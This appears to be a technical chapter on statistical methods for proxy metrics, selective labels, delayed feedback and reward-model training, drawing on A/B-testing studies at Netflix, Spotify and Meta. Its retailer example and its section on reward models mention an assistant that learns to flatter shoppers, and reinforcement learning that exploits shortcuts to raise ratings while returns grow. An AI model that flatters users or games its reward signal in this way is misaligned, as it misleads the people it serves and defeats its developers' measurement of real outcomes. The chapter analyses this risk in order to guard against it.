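Often nobody designed an audit, and outcomes exist only for cases that someone acted on, which statisticians call selective labels. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The studies of code survival could follow only code that projects had accepted, so they had no outcomes for rejected changes. The retailer's records cover only conversations that ended in a purchase, so they cannot show whether shoppers who left would have been happy with the product.

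Weighting can help if the decision depended only on recorded information and every kind of case had some chance of selection. If a bank approved 80 percent of applicants with one credit score and 20 percent with another, choosing at random within each group, it could weight the approved applicants' repayments by 1/0.8 and 1/0.2. But a loan officer may have relied on impressions from the interview that were never recorded. Applicants who received a loan would then differ from those with the same score who did not, and weights based on the score could not correct for this.

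The error can be very large when the outcome itself affects whose outcomes are recorded. Suppose 1,000 buyers all gave five stars, but 800 kept their shoes and 200 returned them. The retailer knows the outcomes only for buyers who contacted customer service, which 5 percent of those who kept their shoes and half of those who returned them did. It therefore sees 40 buyers who kept their shoes and 100 who returned them, and calculates that 29 percent kept them instead of 80 percent. Weighting by rating doesn't change this result, because every buyer gave the same rating and so gets the same weight. A larger sample collected the same way would have the same bias.

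If a group has no chance of selection, its weight would be one divided by zero, and no formula can replace the missing outcomes. The retailer can still calculate limits on the overall share of shoes kept. Suppose it has no outcomes for 15 percent of the chats and estimates that buyers kept 62 percent of the shoes in the rest. The overall share must lie between $0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 53$ percent if everyone in the missing group returned their shoes and 68 percent if everyone in it kept them. To narrow this range, the retailer must either assume that the missing cases resemble others with the same rating or collect some outcomes for them.

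To collect outcomes for cases they would normally reject, decision-makers have to accept a few at random. A bank can do this with small loans and treat the losses as the price of the information. A software project could run a random selection of rejected changes in a test environment, though this would not show how they perform in daily use. In medicine, giving patients a treatment that doctors believe is harmful would be unethical, so some outcomes will remain unknown.

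A random sample can also stop being random during follow-up. In the first Penda study, most patients did not answer the call about their recovery, and those who did may have differed from the rest. The retailer has an advantage because its records include every return, whether or not the buyer replies to a survey.

Delay causes a similar problem even when the records are complete. The retailer can audit only chats that are at least 60 days old, but many of its ratings are newer. If it has changed the assistant since the audited chats, or if the new chats come from the holiday season, the old residuals may not apply. Using them requires the comparability assumption again. The retailer can keep auditing a random sample every week to check whether the average residual is stable, but it will learn about any change at least 60 days late.

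## How much weight should each signal get?

When the retailer compares two versions of its assistant, it gets a precise difference in ratings and a noisy difference in outcomes. If the new version has higher ratings but slightly more returns, the retailer has to decide how much each difference should count.

Companies that run many A/B tests (randomised experiments on their users) often face this choice. A streaming service wants its subscribers to stay, but most changes affect retention too little to detect, while effects on viewing are easier to measure. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives weights for a company that measures both.

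### A precise proxy and a noisy outcome

For each change under test, let $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_Y$ be its true effects on the proxy and the outcome, and let $\hat\Delta_S$ and $\hat\Delta_Y$ be the estimates from the experiment. Chou combines the estimates into one number,

$$\hat Z = a\,\hat\Delta_S + (1-a)\,\hat\Delta_Y,$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. The company launches the change if $\hat Z$ is more than $z$ standard errors above zero. A value of $z = 1.645$ gives a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The best $a$ is the one with the largest average gain in the outcome, counting zero for every change that the company does not launch.

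Two matrices determine the answer. The first, $\Sigma$, contains the variances and the covariance of the true effects across the company's experiments. The covariance is large if changes that help the proxy also tend to help the outcome. The second, $\Omega$, contains the variances and the covariance of the two measurements across individual people. With $n$ people in each arm of an experiment, the noise in the estimated effects has the covariance matrix $2\Omega/n$. If the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the best weights are approximately

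$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ 1-a \end{pmatrix} \propto \left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \begin{pmatrix}\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta_S,\Delta_Y)\\ \operatorname{Var}(\Delta_Y)\end{pmatrix},$$

where one divides the two results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The approximation needs a large enough experiment, and Chou gives a formula for the minimum size.

This formula is a penalised regression. If the company knew the true effects on both measures and used them to predict the effect on the outcome, the outcome would get all the weight, because it predicts itself perfectly. When the estimates are noisy, the formula adds a penalty, like the ridge term that stabilised weights in small audit samples. A measure loses weight if its noise is large compared with the variation in its true effects. As $n$ grows, the penalty shrinks and the weight moves to the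 outcome. A stricter test (a larger $z$) raises the penalty and favours the more precise measure.

#### The weights in Chou's simulation

Chou's simulation uses

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.08\\ 0.08 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix}25 & 8\\ 8 & 16\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the outcome, and the correlation between the two effects is 0.8. With 1,000 people per arm, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 for the proxy and 0.18 for the outcome. The noise is therefore much smaller than a typical effect on the proxy but larger than a typical effect on the outcome.

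The penalty multiplies $\Omega$ by $(1+1.645^2)\times 2/1{,}000 = 0.00741$. Adding the result to $\Sigma$ gives a matrix with 1.1853 and 0.1286 on the diagonal and 0.1393 off it. Inverting a two-by-two matrix and leaving out the common factor gives

$$\begin{aligned} a &\propto 0.1286\times 0.08 - 0.1393\times 0.01 = 0.00889,\\ 1-a &\propto 1.1853\times 0.01 - 0.1393\times 0.08 = 0.00071. \end{aligned}$$

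The proxy's weight is therefore $0.00889/0.00960$, or about 93 percent. The table shows the same calculation for larger experiments, along with the total expected gain in the outcome over 100 experiments, from Chou's formula for the expected return. A company that knew every true effect would gain 4.0.

| People per arm | Weight on proxy | Gain, proxy only | Gain, outcome only | Gain, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
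| 1,000 | 93% | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 37% | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 11% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

In small experiments, the blend is hardly better than the proxy alone. Its advantage is largest when the two measures are about equally useful on their own, and even then it gains only about 9 percent over the proxy. A company with a proxy this good would lose little by getting the weights somewhat wrong. Chou repeated the simulation with more extreme effects than a normal distribution produces and found the same pattern.

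The percentages depend on the units of the two measures. If the company divided each measure by the standard deviation of its true effects, the proxy's weights would be 99, 85 and 56 percent, but its launch decisions would stay the same. The weights also depend on the launch rule. If the company launched every change with $\hat Z$ above zero, it would set $z=0$, and with 1,000 people per arm, the proxy's weight in the original units would fall from 93 to 46 percent.

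#### Why larger experiments can make more mistakes

A change that has no effect on the outcome usually still has some effect on the proxy, because the two effects are not perfectly correlated. In the simulation, these proxy effects have a standard deviation of 0.6. About half are positive, and a larger experiment correctly detects more of them. A company that uses only the proxy would therefore launch 28 percent of these useless changes with 1,000 people per arm, 39 percent with 5,000 and 45 percent with 20,000.

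With the blend, the figures are 28, 30 and 21 percent. They eventually fall towards 5 percent as the weight moves to the outcome, but they are still far above it at these sizes. The weights maximise the average gain, and launching a change with no effect does not lower that average. If useless changes are expensive to build and maintain, a company should give the outcome more weight than the formula does.

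#### Clicks and plays at Netflix

Chou applied the method to 15 tests with 50 treatment arms at Netflix. The outcome was a measure called plays, and the proxy was clicks, which come before plays. About 60 percent of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, and about 25 percent had one on plays. At the median size of about 5 million people per arm, the best blend had 52 percent of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million people per arm, all the weight went to clicks, and at 25 million, about 90 percent went to plays.

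Clicks alone had a higher expected return than plays alone at every size in the data, and the blend had the highest. The returns come from the same model that produced the weights, so the blend was almost certain to come out highest. The comparison shows what the method recommends for a real company, but it is weak evidence that launches based on the blend turned out better.

The quality of the proxy also affects how many experiments a company should run. In the simulation, with a good proxy, twenty experiments with 1,000 people per arm produce about 17 times the gain of one with 20,000. This assumes the company has twenty equally promising ideas and that tests require no resources other than users. With a poor proxy, Chou recommends fewer, larger experiments.

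### Learning the link from past experiments

The formula needs the covariance of the true effects, but a company sees only estimates. An obvious solution is to plot the estimated effects of past experiments on the outcome against those on the proxy and fit a line. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their simulated example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The noise in each estimate has twice the variance of the true effects, and the noise in the two estimates has a correlation of 0.7. The estimated effects then have a correlation of

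$$\frac{0.2 + 2\times 0.7}{1+2} = 0.53.$$

The noise is correlated because the same people supply both measurements. If chance puts more enthusiastic shoppers in the group with the new assistant, ratings and purchases both look better, even if the new assistant is no better. Tripuraneni and colleagues found noise correlations of about 0.6 for many proxies in 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google.

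Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce this bias, because each new one has the same kind of noise. The bias can even hide a harmful relationship. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which can raise clicks and reduce purchases even though people who click more usually buy more. If the true effects in the earlier example had a correlation of −0.2, the estimated effects would still have a correlation of 0.4.

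One remedy is to estimate the noise from individual users and subtract it. In the example, subtracting $2\times 0.7$ from the numerator and 2 from the denominator leaves the true 0.2. Bibaut and colleagues tested the method on 96 comparisons at Netflix. With only 1 million users per experiment, the fitted line was about 50 percent steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63 percent.

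Another remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves, as Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) propose in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*. The effect on the proxy comes from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. In simplified form, the slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i \hat\Delta_{S,i}^{(1)}\,\hat\Delta_{Y,i}^{(2)}}{\sum_i \hat\Delta_{S,i}^{(1)}\,\hat\Delta_{S,i}^{(2)}},$$

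where $i$ runs over experiments and the numbers in brackets indicate the half. Both halves have the same true effects, but they contain different people, so their noise is independent. A surplus of enthusiastic shoppers in the first half has no influence on the estimate from the second. Over many experiments, the products of the noise average to zero and the products of the true effects remain. Each half has fewer people, so the method needs many experiments to give a stable slope.

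Neither remedy makes the slope valid for every new change. The slope measures the proxy's effect on the outcome only if the changes affect the outcome entirely through the proxy, or if their other effects on the outcome are unrelated to their effects on the proxy. Flattery that raises ratings and leads people to buy the wrong products violates both conditions.

#### Choosing among proxies

A company with several proxies has to balance how many effects each one detects against how well it correlates with the long-term outcome. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. Measures that detected more effects were usually less correlated with the long-term outcome. The early value of the outcome itself detected the fewest effects and had the highest correlation. In small experiments,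 a company may have to accept a less correlated proxy because the more correlated ones are too noisy.

Even a carefully built proxy may be only slightly better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome, and both are normal with mean zero, they have the same sign with probability

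$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

The best combination that Tripuraneni and colleagues found had a correlation of 0.30 on tests not used to build it, which corresponds to predicting the right sign about 60 percent of the time. This figure covers all changes, including many with tiny effects whose sign hardly matters.

#### Testing the decision rule itself

A company can also estimate, without using the covariance, how much it would have gained by applying a given rule to all its past experiments. A simple calculation overstates this gain because of the winner's curse. The version that looks best in a test is often partly lucky, so its measured effect tends to exceed its true effect. If the retailer compared two equally good versions with 200 outcomes each, the apparent winner would lead by about 3 percentage points on average.

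Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this as cross-fitting does, by choosing the winner with some of a test's users and measuring its effect in the rest. Using 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain in the company's main outcome by 33 percent, and Netflix adopted the rule. The method assumes little about how the proxy works, but it needs outcome measurements from past experiments.

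### How often early results hold up

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) compares the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities with these methods. It concludes that a change's early and late effects usually have the same sign. Microsoft, for example, reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

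The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average outcome over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full data for about 95 percent of 1,098 treatment arms. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with the full data for the roughly 79 percent of arms that had no significant effect over 63 days.

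Of the arms that Netflix would have launched after 14 days, 79 percent were also significantly positive over 63 days. The 14-day tests found only 65 percent of the arms that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, but they would never have led Netflix to launch an arm with a significantly negative effect. Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many short tests to find the same number of improvements, but it could run up to four times as many. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so it is easier to predict than outcomes months later.

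Zhang and colleagues predicted the outcome only from its own early values. Many workshop participants considered such simple proxies hard to improve on. An early measurement of the outcome is usually close to the later one, and a manager can see why it moved. A complicated index may be slightly more accurate, but people stop trusting it if nobody can explain its results. Simple proxies work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for completely new products, and where a company can raise revenue now in ways that lose it users later.

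#### Known reversals

Sigerson and colleagues list three areas where reversals are more common: the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money in games, and some pricing experiments. When Facebook limited notifications to the more relevant ones, people initially spent less time on the service, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

YouTube had a similar experience when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

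Facebook also ran the opposite experiment, removing some of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

In all three cases, the lower-quality service attracted more activity at first. An assistant that flatters its users could have the same effect, so the general rule that signs agree is least reassuring for the changes that assistant developers should worry about.

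Effects can also change in size without changing sign. When Pinterest added a badge to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7 percent, but the effect later shrank to 2.5 percent. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of additional advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The claim that reversals are rare rests largely on participants' experience, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so nobody learns how those effects would have developed. However, participants thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

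As in medicine, a proxy may work for only some kinds of change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* warns against applying a formula learned from notification experiments to changes in ranking. *Many Hands Make Light Work* supports this with data from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. For about 77 percent of roughly 1,000 measures, the link between early and late effects differed significantly between the 50 most similar experiments and the rest. The analysis did not separate true effects from noise, so noise may explain part of the difference.

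### From A/B tests to reward models

The retailer can use Chou's formula directly when it chooses between two finished versions of its assistant. Suppose it has 5,000 rated chats for each version and the outcomes of 200 other purchases for each. The standard error is then about 0.02 stars for the difference in ratings and 4 percentage points for the difference in the share of products kept. Suppose also that the true effects of past changes had a standard deviation of 0.1 stars for ratings and 3 percentage points for the share kept, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two.

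If the retailer simply wants the version that is more likely to be better, it can set $z=0$. Before rescaling, the weights then give the best estimate of the true effect on the outcome, in percentage points:

$$\text{estimated effect} = 10\,\hat\Delta_S + 0.30\,\hat\Delta_Y.$$

If the new version gains 0.1 stars and the share of products that buyers keep falls by 2 points, the estimate is $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$ points in favour of the new version. If the true effects were uncorrelated, the ratings would get no weight and the estimate would be −0.7 points. The decision therefore depends on the correlation, which the retailer knows least about because it has few past comparisons with enough outcomes.

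A reward model needs weights for a different purpose, scoring one reply at a time, so the noise doesn't average out over a group of users. The formula also doesn't account for biases that affect every chat, such as a preference for long answers. Scores trained on comparisons have no unit, so a weight of one half means something different each time the model is retrained, unless the developer first rescales the score.

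The biggest difference is that training selects for whatever raises the score, whereas the covariance in Chou's formula comes from past changes, most of which people made for other reasons. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that notices people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. Reinforcement learning can find such shortcuts even if nobody intends it, and a higher weight on the rating increases the reward for using them.

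Social media ranking is probably the closest existing case. Platforms score each item with a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that a person will click on it or share it, and show the items with the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues report that the companies at their workshop had no agreed method for finding the weights that keep the most users. Experiments would have to be large and long, and there are too many combinations of weights to test. Past records are plentiful but confounded.

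A developer can still test different weights. The retailer could train several assistants with different weights on predicted satisfaction and predicted keeping, then compare the share of products that buyers keep. With five assistants and 400 outcomes, each assistant would have 80 outcomes, and each share would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even if all five were equally good, the one with the highest share would, on average, appear about 5 points better than it was. The retailer would do better to compare two very different weights and measure the winner again on new purchases.

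## How is a reward model trained when the outcomes arrive late?

The retailer has 10,000 ratings and 400 outcomes, and its newest chats have ratings but no outcomes yet. It can train a reward model on both at once, or train it on the ratings first and then adjust it to the outcomes. It can also predict each missing outcome and revise the prediction as evidence arrives.

### Joint and staged training

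In joint training, the developer adds two losses,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_S(\theta; j) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_Y(\theta; i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_S$ is the loss on one of the $N$ ratings, $\ell_Y$ is the loss on one of the $n$ outcomes, and $\lambda$ is the mixing weight. Each sum has its own average. If the retailer simply added up all 10,400 losses, the outcomes would supply less than 4 percent of the terms, and the model would learn almost entirely from ratings.

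A model with a single output has to compromise between the two labels. Suppose that after a certain kind of chat, 90 percent of shoppers say they are satisfied and 60 percent keep the product. If both datasets contain the same share of these chats, the output with the lowest loss is $(0.9+0.6\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. This is 0.75 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.66 for $\lambda=4$, so it matches neither the satisfaction rate nor the rate at which shoppers keep the product. A better design has a shared network with two outputs, one for the rating and one for keeping the product. The ratings help the shared network learn features of the chats, while the second output learns only from outcomes. The retailer can choose $\lambda$ by checking predictions against outcomes it left out of training. The design fails if the features that predict ratings are poor predictors of outcomes, or if $\lambda$ is so large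 that the model memorises the 400 cases.

In staged training, the developer first fits the model to the ratings, which gives parameters $\theta_S$, and then continues with the outcomes:

$$L_2(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_Y(\theta; i) + \mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta_S\rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\mu$ keeps the model close to what it learned from the ratings. If it is too small, the model overfits the outcomes and loses this information, but if it is too large, training on the outcomes barely changes the model.

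A more cautious version keeps the first model's score $r(x)$ fixed and fits only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that the predicted chance that the customer keeps the purchase is $\sigma(a+b\,r(x))$. The retailer has enough outcomes to fit two numbers. However, a positive $b$ leaves the replies ranked in the same order, so the assistant would still learn to flatter. To learn that flattery leads to returns, the model has to use more than the old score, and it needs enough outcomes from flattering chats.

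### A sale that has not happened yet

Both designs assume that each outcome is known, but online advertisers often cannot wait for every outcome. They want to predict conversions, which are purchases or similar actions after a click, and *Display advertising* (2017) notes that the delay can range from a few milliseconds to months. A company that waits for every label trains on old data, but training immediately requires deciding how to treat clicks that have not yet led to a conversion.

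Counting them as failures can reverse the order of two advertisements. Suppose 20 percent of people who click on an advertisement for headphones eventually buy them, after 2 days on average. For a sofa, 30 percent eventually buy, after 20 days on average. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the sales so far are:

| Days since the click | Headphones | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6% | 2.9% |
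| 7 | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Eventually | 20% | 30% |

After a week, a model that treats missing sales as failures would rate the headphones more than twice as highly as the sofa. It would also underrate new advertisements, because all their clicks are recent.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with this by modelling the delay as well as the sale. Let $p$ be the probability that a click eventually leads to a sale, and let $k$ be one divided by the average delay. Both depend on the features of the case. The loss is

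$$\begin{aligned}\text{sold after } d \text{ days:}\quad & -\log p-\log k+kd,\\ \text{not sold after } e \text{ days:}\quad & -\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{-ke}\right).\end{aligned}$$

The second line covers both people who will never buy (probability $1-p$) and people who will buy but have not done so yet (probability $p\,e^{-ke}$). For the sofa, the loss on a click without a sale is 0 at the moment of the click, so the click does not yet affect the model. The loss rises to 0.09 after 7 days and 0.34 after 60, close to the 0.36 for a definite failure. Under this model, someone who has not bought the sofa after 7 days has a 23 percent chance of buying it later, and after 60 days the chance is 2 percent. Developers fit both parts of the model together. They then keep only the part that predicts $p$, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019)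 explains.

The correction depends on knowing the delay. If 2.9 percent of people have bought the sofa after 2 days, the eventual share is 30 percent with an average delay of 20 days but 16 percent with an average delay of 10. Two days of data can hardly distinguish the two, so the delay has to be estimated from older cases. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) found that Chapelle's model predicted delayed cases better than methods that ignored the delay, but was somewhat unstable on one public dataset, probably because the real delays were not exponential. Later methods drop the exponential assumption, but many still assume that the pattern of delays stays the same, a weakness that *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out. If a discount makes people buy sooner, such a model will predict too many later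 sales.

*Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a simpler method that some companies use to update their models continuously. Every click enters the training data as a failure, and if a sale follows, the same click enters again as a success. With 100 clicks and 20 sales, the data contain 120 records, and the share of successes is $b = 20/120 = 0.167$. The company can correct the model's output with the formula $b/(1-b)$, which gives the true rate of 0.20. This correction works while clicks and sales arrive at a steady rate. If clicks suddenly double, the new failures arrive before the new sales, and the estimate is too low for a while.

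The benefit of correcting labels depends on the delay. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) compared an uncorrected model, which counted missing sales as failures, with one that had the final labels. The gap between them widened as the delay grew, but the uncorrected model did better on the quickest sales.

For the retailer, the bias goes the other way, because buyers who will later return the product count as satisfied until they do. If 20 percent of buyers return the product within 60 days, and 40 percent of those returns arrive in the first 10 days, then 92 percent of ten-day-old purchases still look like successes, when the true figure is 80 percent. A reward model trained on those labels would favour whatever the newest version of the assistant does. A retailer that also wants to count chats without a purchase faces two delays, first until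 the sale and then until the return. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) tackles a problem of this kind.

### Revising a predicted outcome

Chapelle's model learns only from the time that has passed, but people often do other things in the meantime that help predict the outcome. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to 60 days later, but a new show has no 60-day result yet. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), the first paper on Spotify's method, found that shows differ greatly in how well they hold listeners, even within one category, so the category is a poor guide. In a fuller version with the same title, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) predict each show's 60-day result and update the prediction every day.

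The method uses Bayesian updating, which starts from a belief based on past cases (the prior) and shifts it as evidence arrives. A small version has only two results, an early one and a final one. Suppose that across shows, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. Individual listeners vary around their show's average with variance $\sigma^2$, and their early and final results also have correlation $\rho$. If $m$ listeners have an average early result of $\bar y_1$, the prediction for the show's final result is

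$$\rho\,\frac{m}{m+\sigma^2}\,\bar y_1, \qquad\text{with variance}\qquad 1-\rho^2\,\frac{m}{m+\sigma^2}.$$

For example, with $\rho=0.8$, $\sigma^2=100$ and 100 listeners, an early result of 2 gives a prediction of $0.8\times0.5\times2=0.8$, with a variance of 0.68. If the final result for the same listeners, weeks later, is 0.4, the prediction drops to $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, with a variance of 0.5. In this example, the early result has no effect once the final one is known, so a misleading early result distorts the prediction only temporarily. A surrogate index, by contrast, uses the prediction in place of the outcome. When $\rho$ is 0, the method learns only from final results, and when $\rho$ is 1, it learns as fast as if there were no delay.

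Spotify's version tracks 60 daily results and learns their averages, variances and correlations from older shows. To choose a recommendation, the algorithm draws a random value from the current belief about each show and picks the show with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, in which an algorithm has to try options to learn which is best. The algorithm sometimes recommends shows with uncertain prospects because they can get a high draw.

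Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations with real listening records for 200 shows. It did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that used only whether people came back on the second day kept choosing the wrong shows, however much data it had. With an uninformative prior, the new algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days for each result. Because the method depends on its prior, it could fail for a new kind of show whose listeners return in an unfamiliar pattern.

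Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a shelf of podcast suggestions, in a system with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked shows by

$$P(\text{discovery}\mid\text{shown})\times E[\text{days of listening in 60 days}\mid\text{discovery}],$$

where a discovery means that someone listens to a show for the first time. The formula multiplies a quick signal by a slow one. A show with a 5 percent chance of discovery and 12 expected days scores 0.60, ahead of one with 8 percent and 6 days, which scores 0.48. The old version estimated the second factor only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows a standard value. The new version used the daily predictions. It ranked shows by their average prediction, without random draws.

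| Change per recommendation shown | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening in 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening in 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Spotify later adopted the method for all users. The test is strong evidence that using early results can avoid much of the waiting, at least when the outcome is more of the same behaviour, as listening on day 10 is part of listening over 60 days. A shopper's early behaviour is less closely tied to a return, although a question to customer service in the first week would probably lower the predicted chance of keeping the product. The retailer could use that predicted chance as the reward and train again once it knows which products were returned.

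### Correcting the loss with trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference removes a consistent error from an average by measuring that error in a small sample. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO treats $\beta\log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ as the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. A reply gets a high score if training has made it more likely. With $h$ for the difference between the scores of two replies, the loss $\ell(h,Z)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, where the label $Z$ records which reply won. Xia and colleagues have $N$ comparisons with a cheap label $\hat Z$ from an AI judge, and $n$ comparisons with both the cheap label and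 a trusted one. Their debiased loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(h_j,\hat Z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left[\ell(h_i,\hat Z_i)-\ell(h_i,Z_i)\right].$$

If the AI judge prefers the longer reply in 80 percent of comparisons and people prefer it in 50 percent, ordinary DPO would learn the judge's 80 percent preference. The second term measures the 30-point excess on the trusted comparisons and subtracts it, so the model learns no preference for length. The weights $w_i$ are needed only if the trusted comparisons came from a different language model than the plentiful data. If each of the two replies is twice as likely under the model that wrote the plentiful data as under the other model, the weight is $2\times2=4$.

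Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. The part of this limit that comes from the trusted labels grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the two labels disagree and $n$ is the number of trusted labels. If they disagree on 10 percent of comparisons, 1,000 trusted labels count like 10,000 in this term. For a trusted comparison on which the labels disagree, however, the correction simplifies to $-w_i$ times the score difference in favour of the trusted winner. This has no lower limit, so a flexible model could keep reducing the loss by memorising those few comparisons. Developers would need to stop training before that happens.

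In three of the experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels at random and then restored the correct labels for 20 percent of the data. In the fourth, a small language model supplied the less trusted labels and a larger one supplied the trusted labels. The two models agreed on 62 percent of comparisons. The table shows how often the trained model's text beat a comparison text. For film reviews, the comparison text came from the starting model, and for the other tasks it came from the dataset. Where an experiment used several settings, the table shows the result for the least random one.

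| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, for all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from two models | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90 percent of the gap for summaries and for the first dialogue task, but only 60 percent in the last row. That row is the most realistic, because random flips don't favour any kind of reply. The experiments don't compare the method with ordinary DPO on the trusted 20 percent alone, so they don't show how much the cheap labels added. A second method in the same paper estimates how often people would prefer the new model's replies. On summaries it raised the win rate from 66 to 72 percent, and giving the trusted labels extra weight raised it to 78 percent.

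The trusted labels were human preferences or the choices of a stronger language model, not delayed outcomes. The retailer could not directly replace them with returns, because each shopper received only one reply and the loss requires two. It could apply the same correction to a loss on single cases, using the predicted outcome as the less trusted label and the observed outcome as the trusted one.

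### AdLlama and the click-through rate

Advertising naturally produces pairs, because thousands of people see the same text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to train AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The researchers all work or used to work at Meta, which owns Facebook.

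Before Meta offered AI suggestions, many advertisers used a tool that tested several human-written texts for one advertisement. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so Jiang and colleagues could attribute differences in clicks to the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views. They formed about 7 million pairs from these texts, and the winner in each pair was the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. However, Meta's system also controls how often each text is shown, so the people who saw the two texts may have differed.

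Jiang and colleagues trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and on new pairs it picked the winner about 57 percent of the time. This is only a little better than guessing, but many of the labels are nearly random. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent and 2,000 views each, the better one comes out ahead only about 64 percent of the time. They also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ordering similar texts.

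The language model went through two stages. It began as Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, which Meta had trained to imitate good rewrites by a larger model and by human contractors. Jiang and colleagues then used PPO to maximise

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\alpha\,\text{length}(y),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, the second term penalises moving away from the imitation model, and the third penalises long texts. The score kept rising during training, but after a while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human preference labels. So even here, human judgment had a role in choosing the final model.

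The A/B test ran for 10 weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model, and advertisers could edit or ignore the model's suggestions. They created about 640,000 text variations.

| Measure per advertiser | Imitation model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | About 3.1% | About 3.3% | +6.7% |
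| Text variations created | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |
| Advertisements created | | | No significant change |
| Views | | | No significant change |

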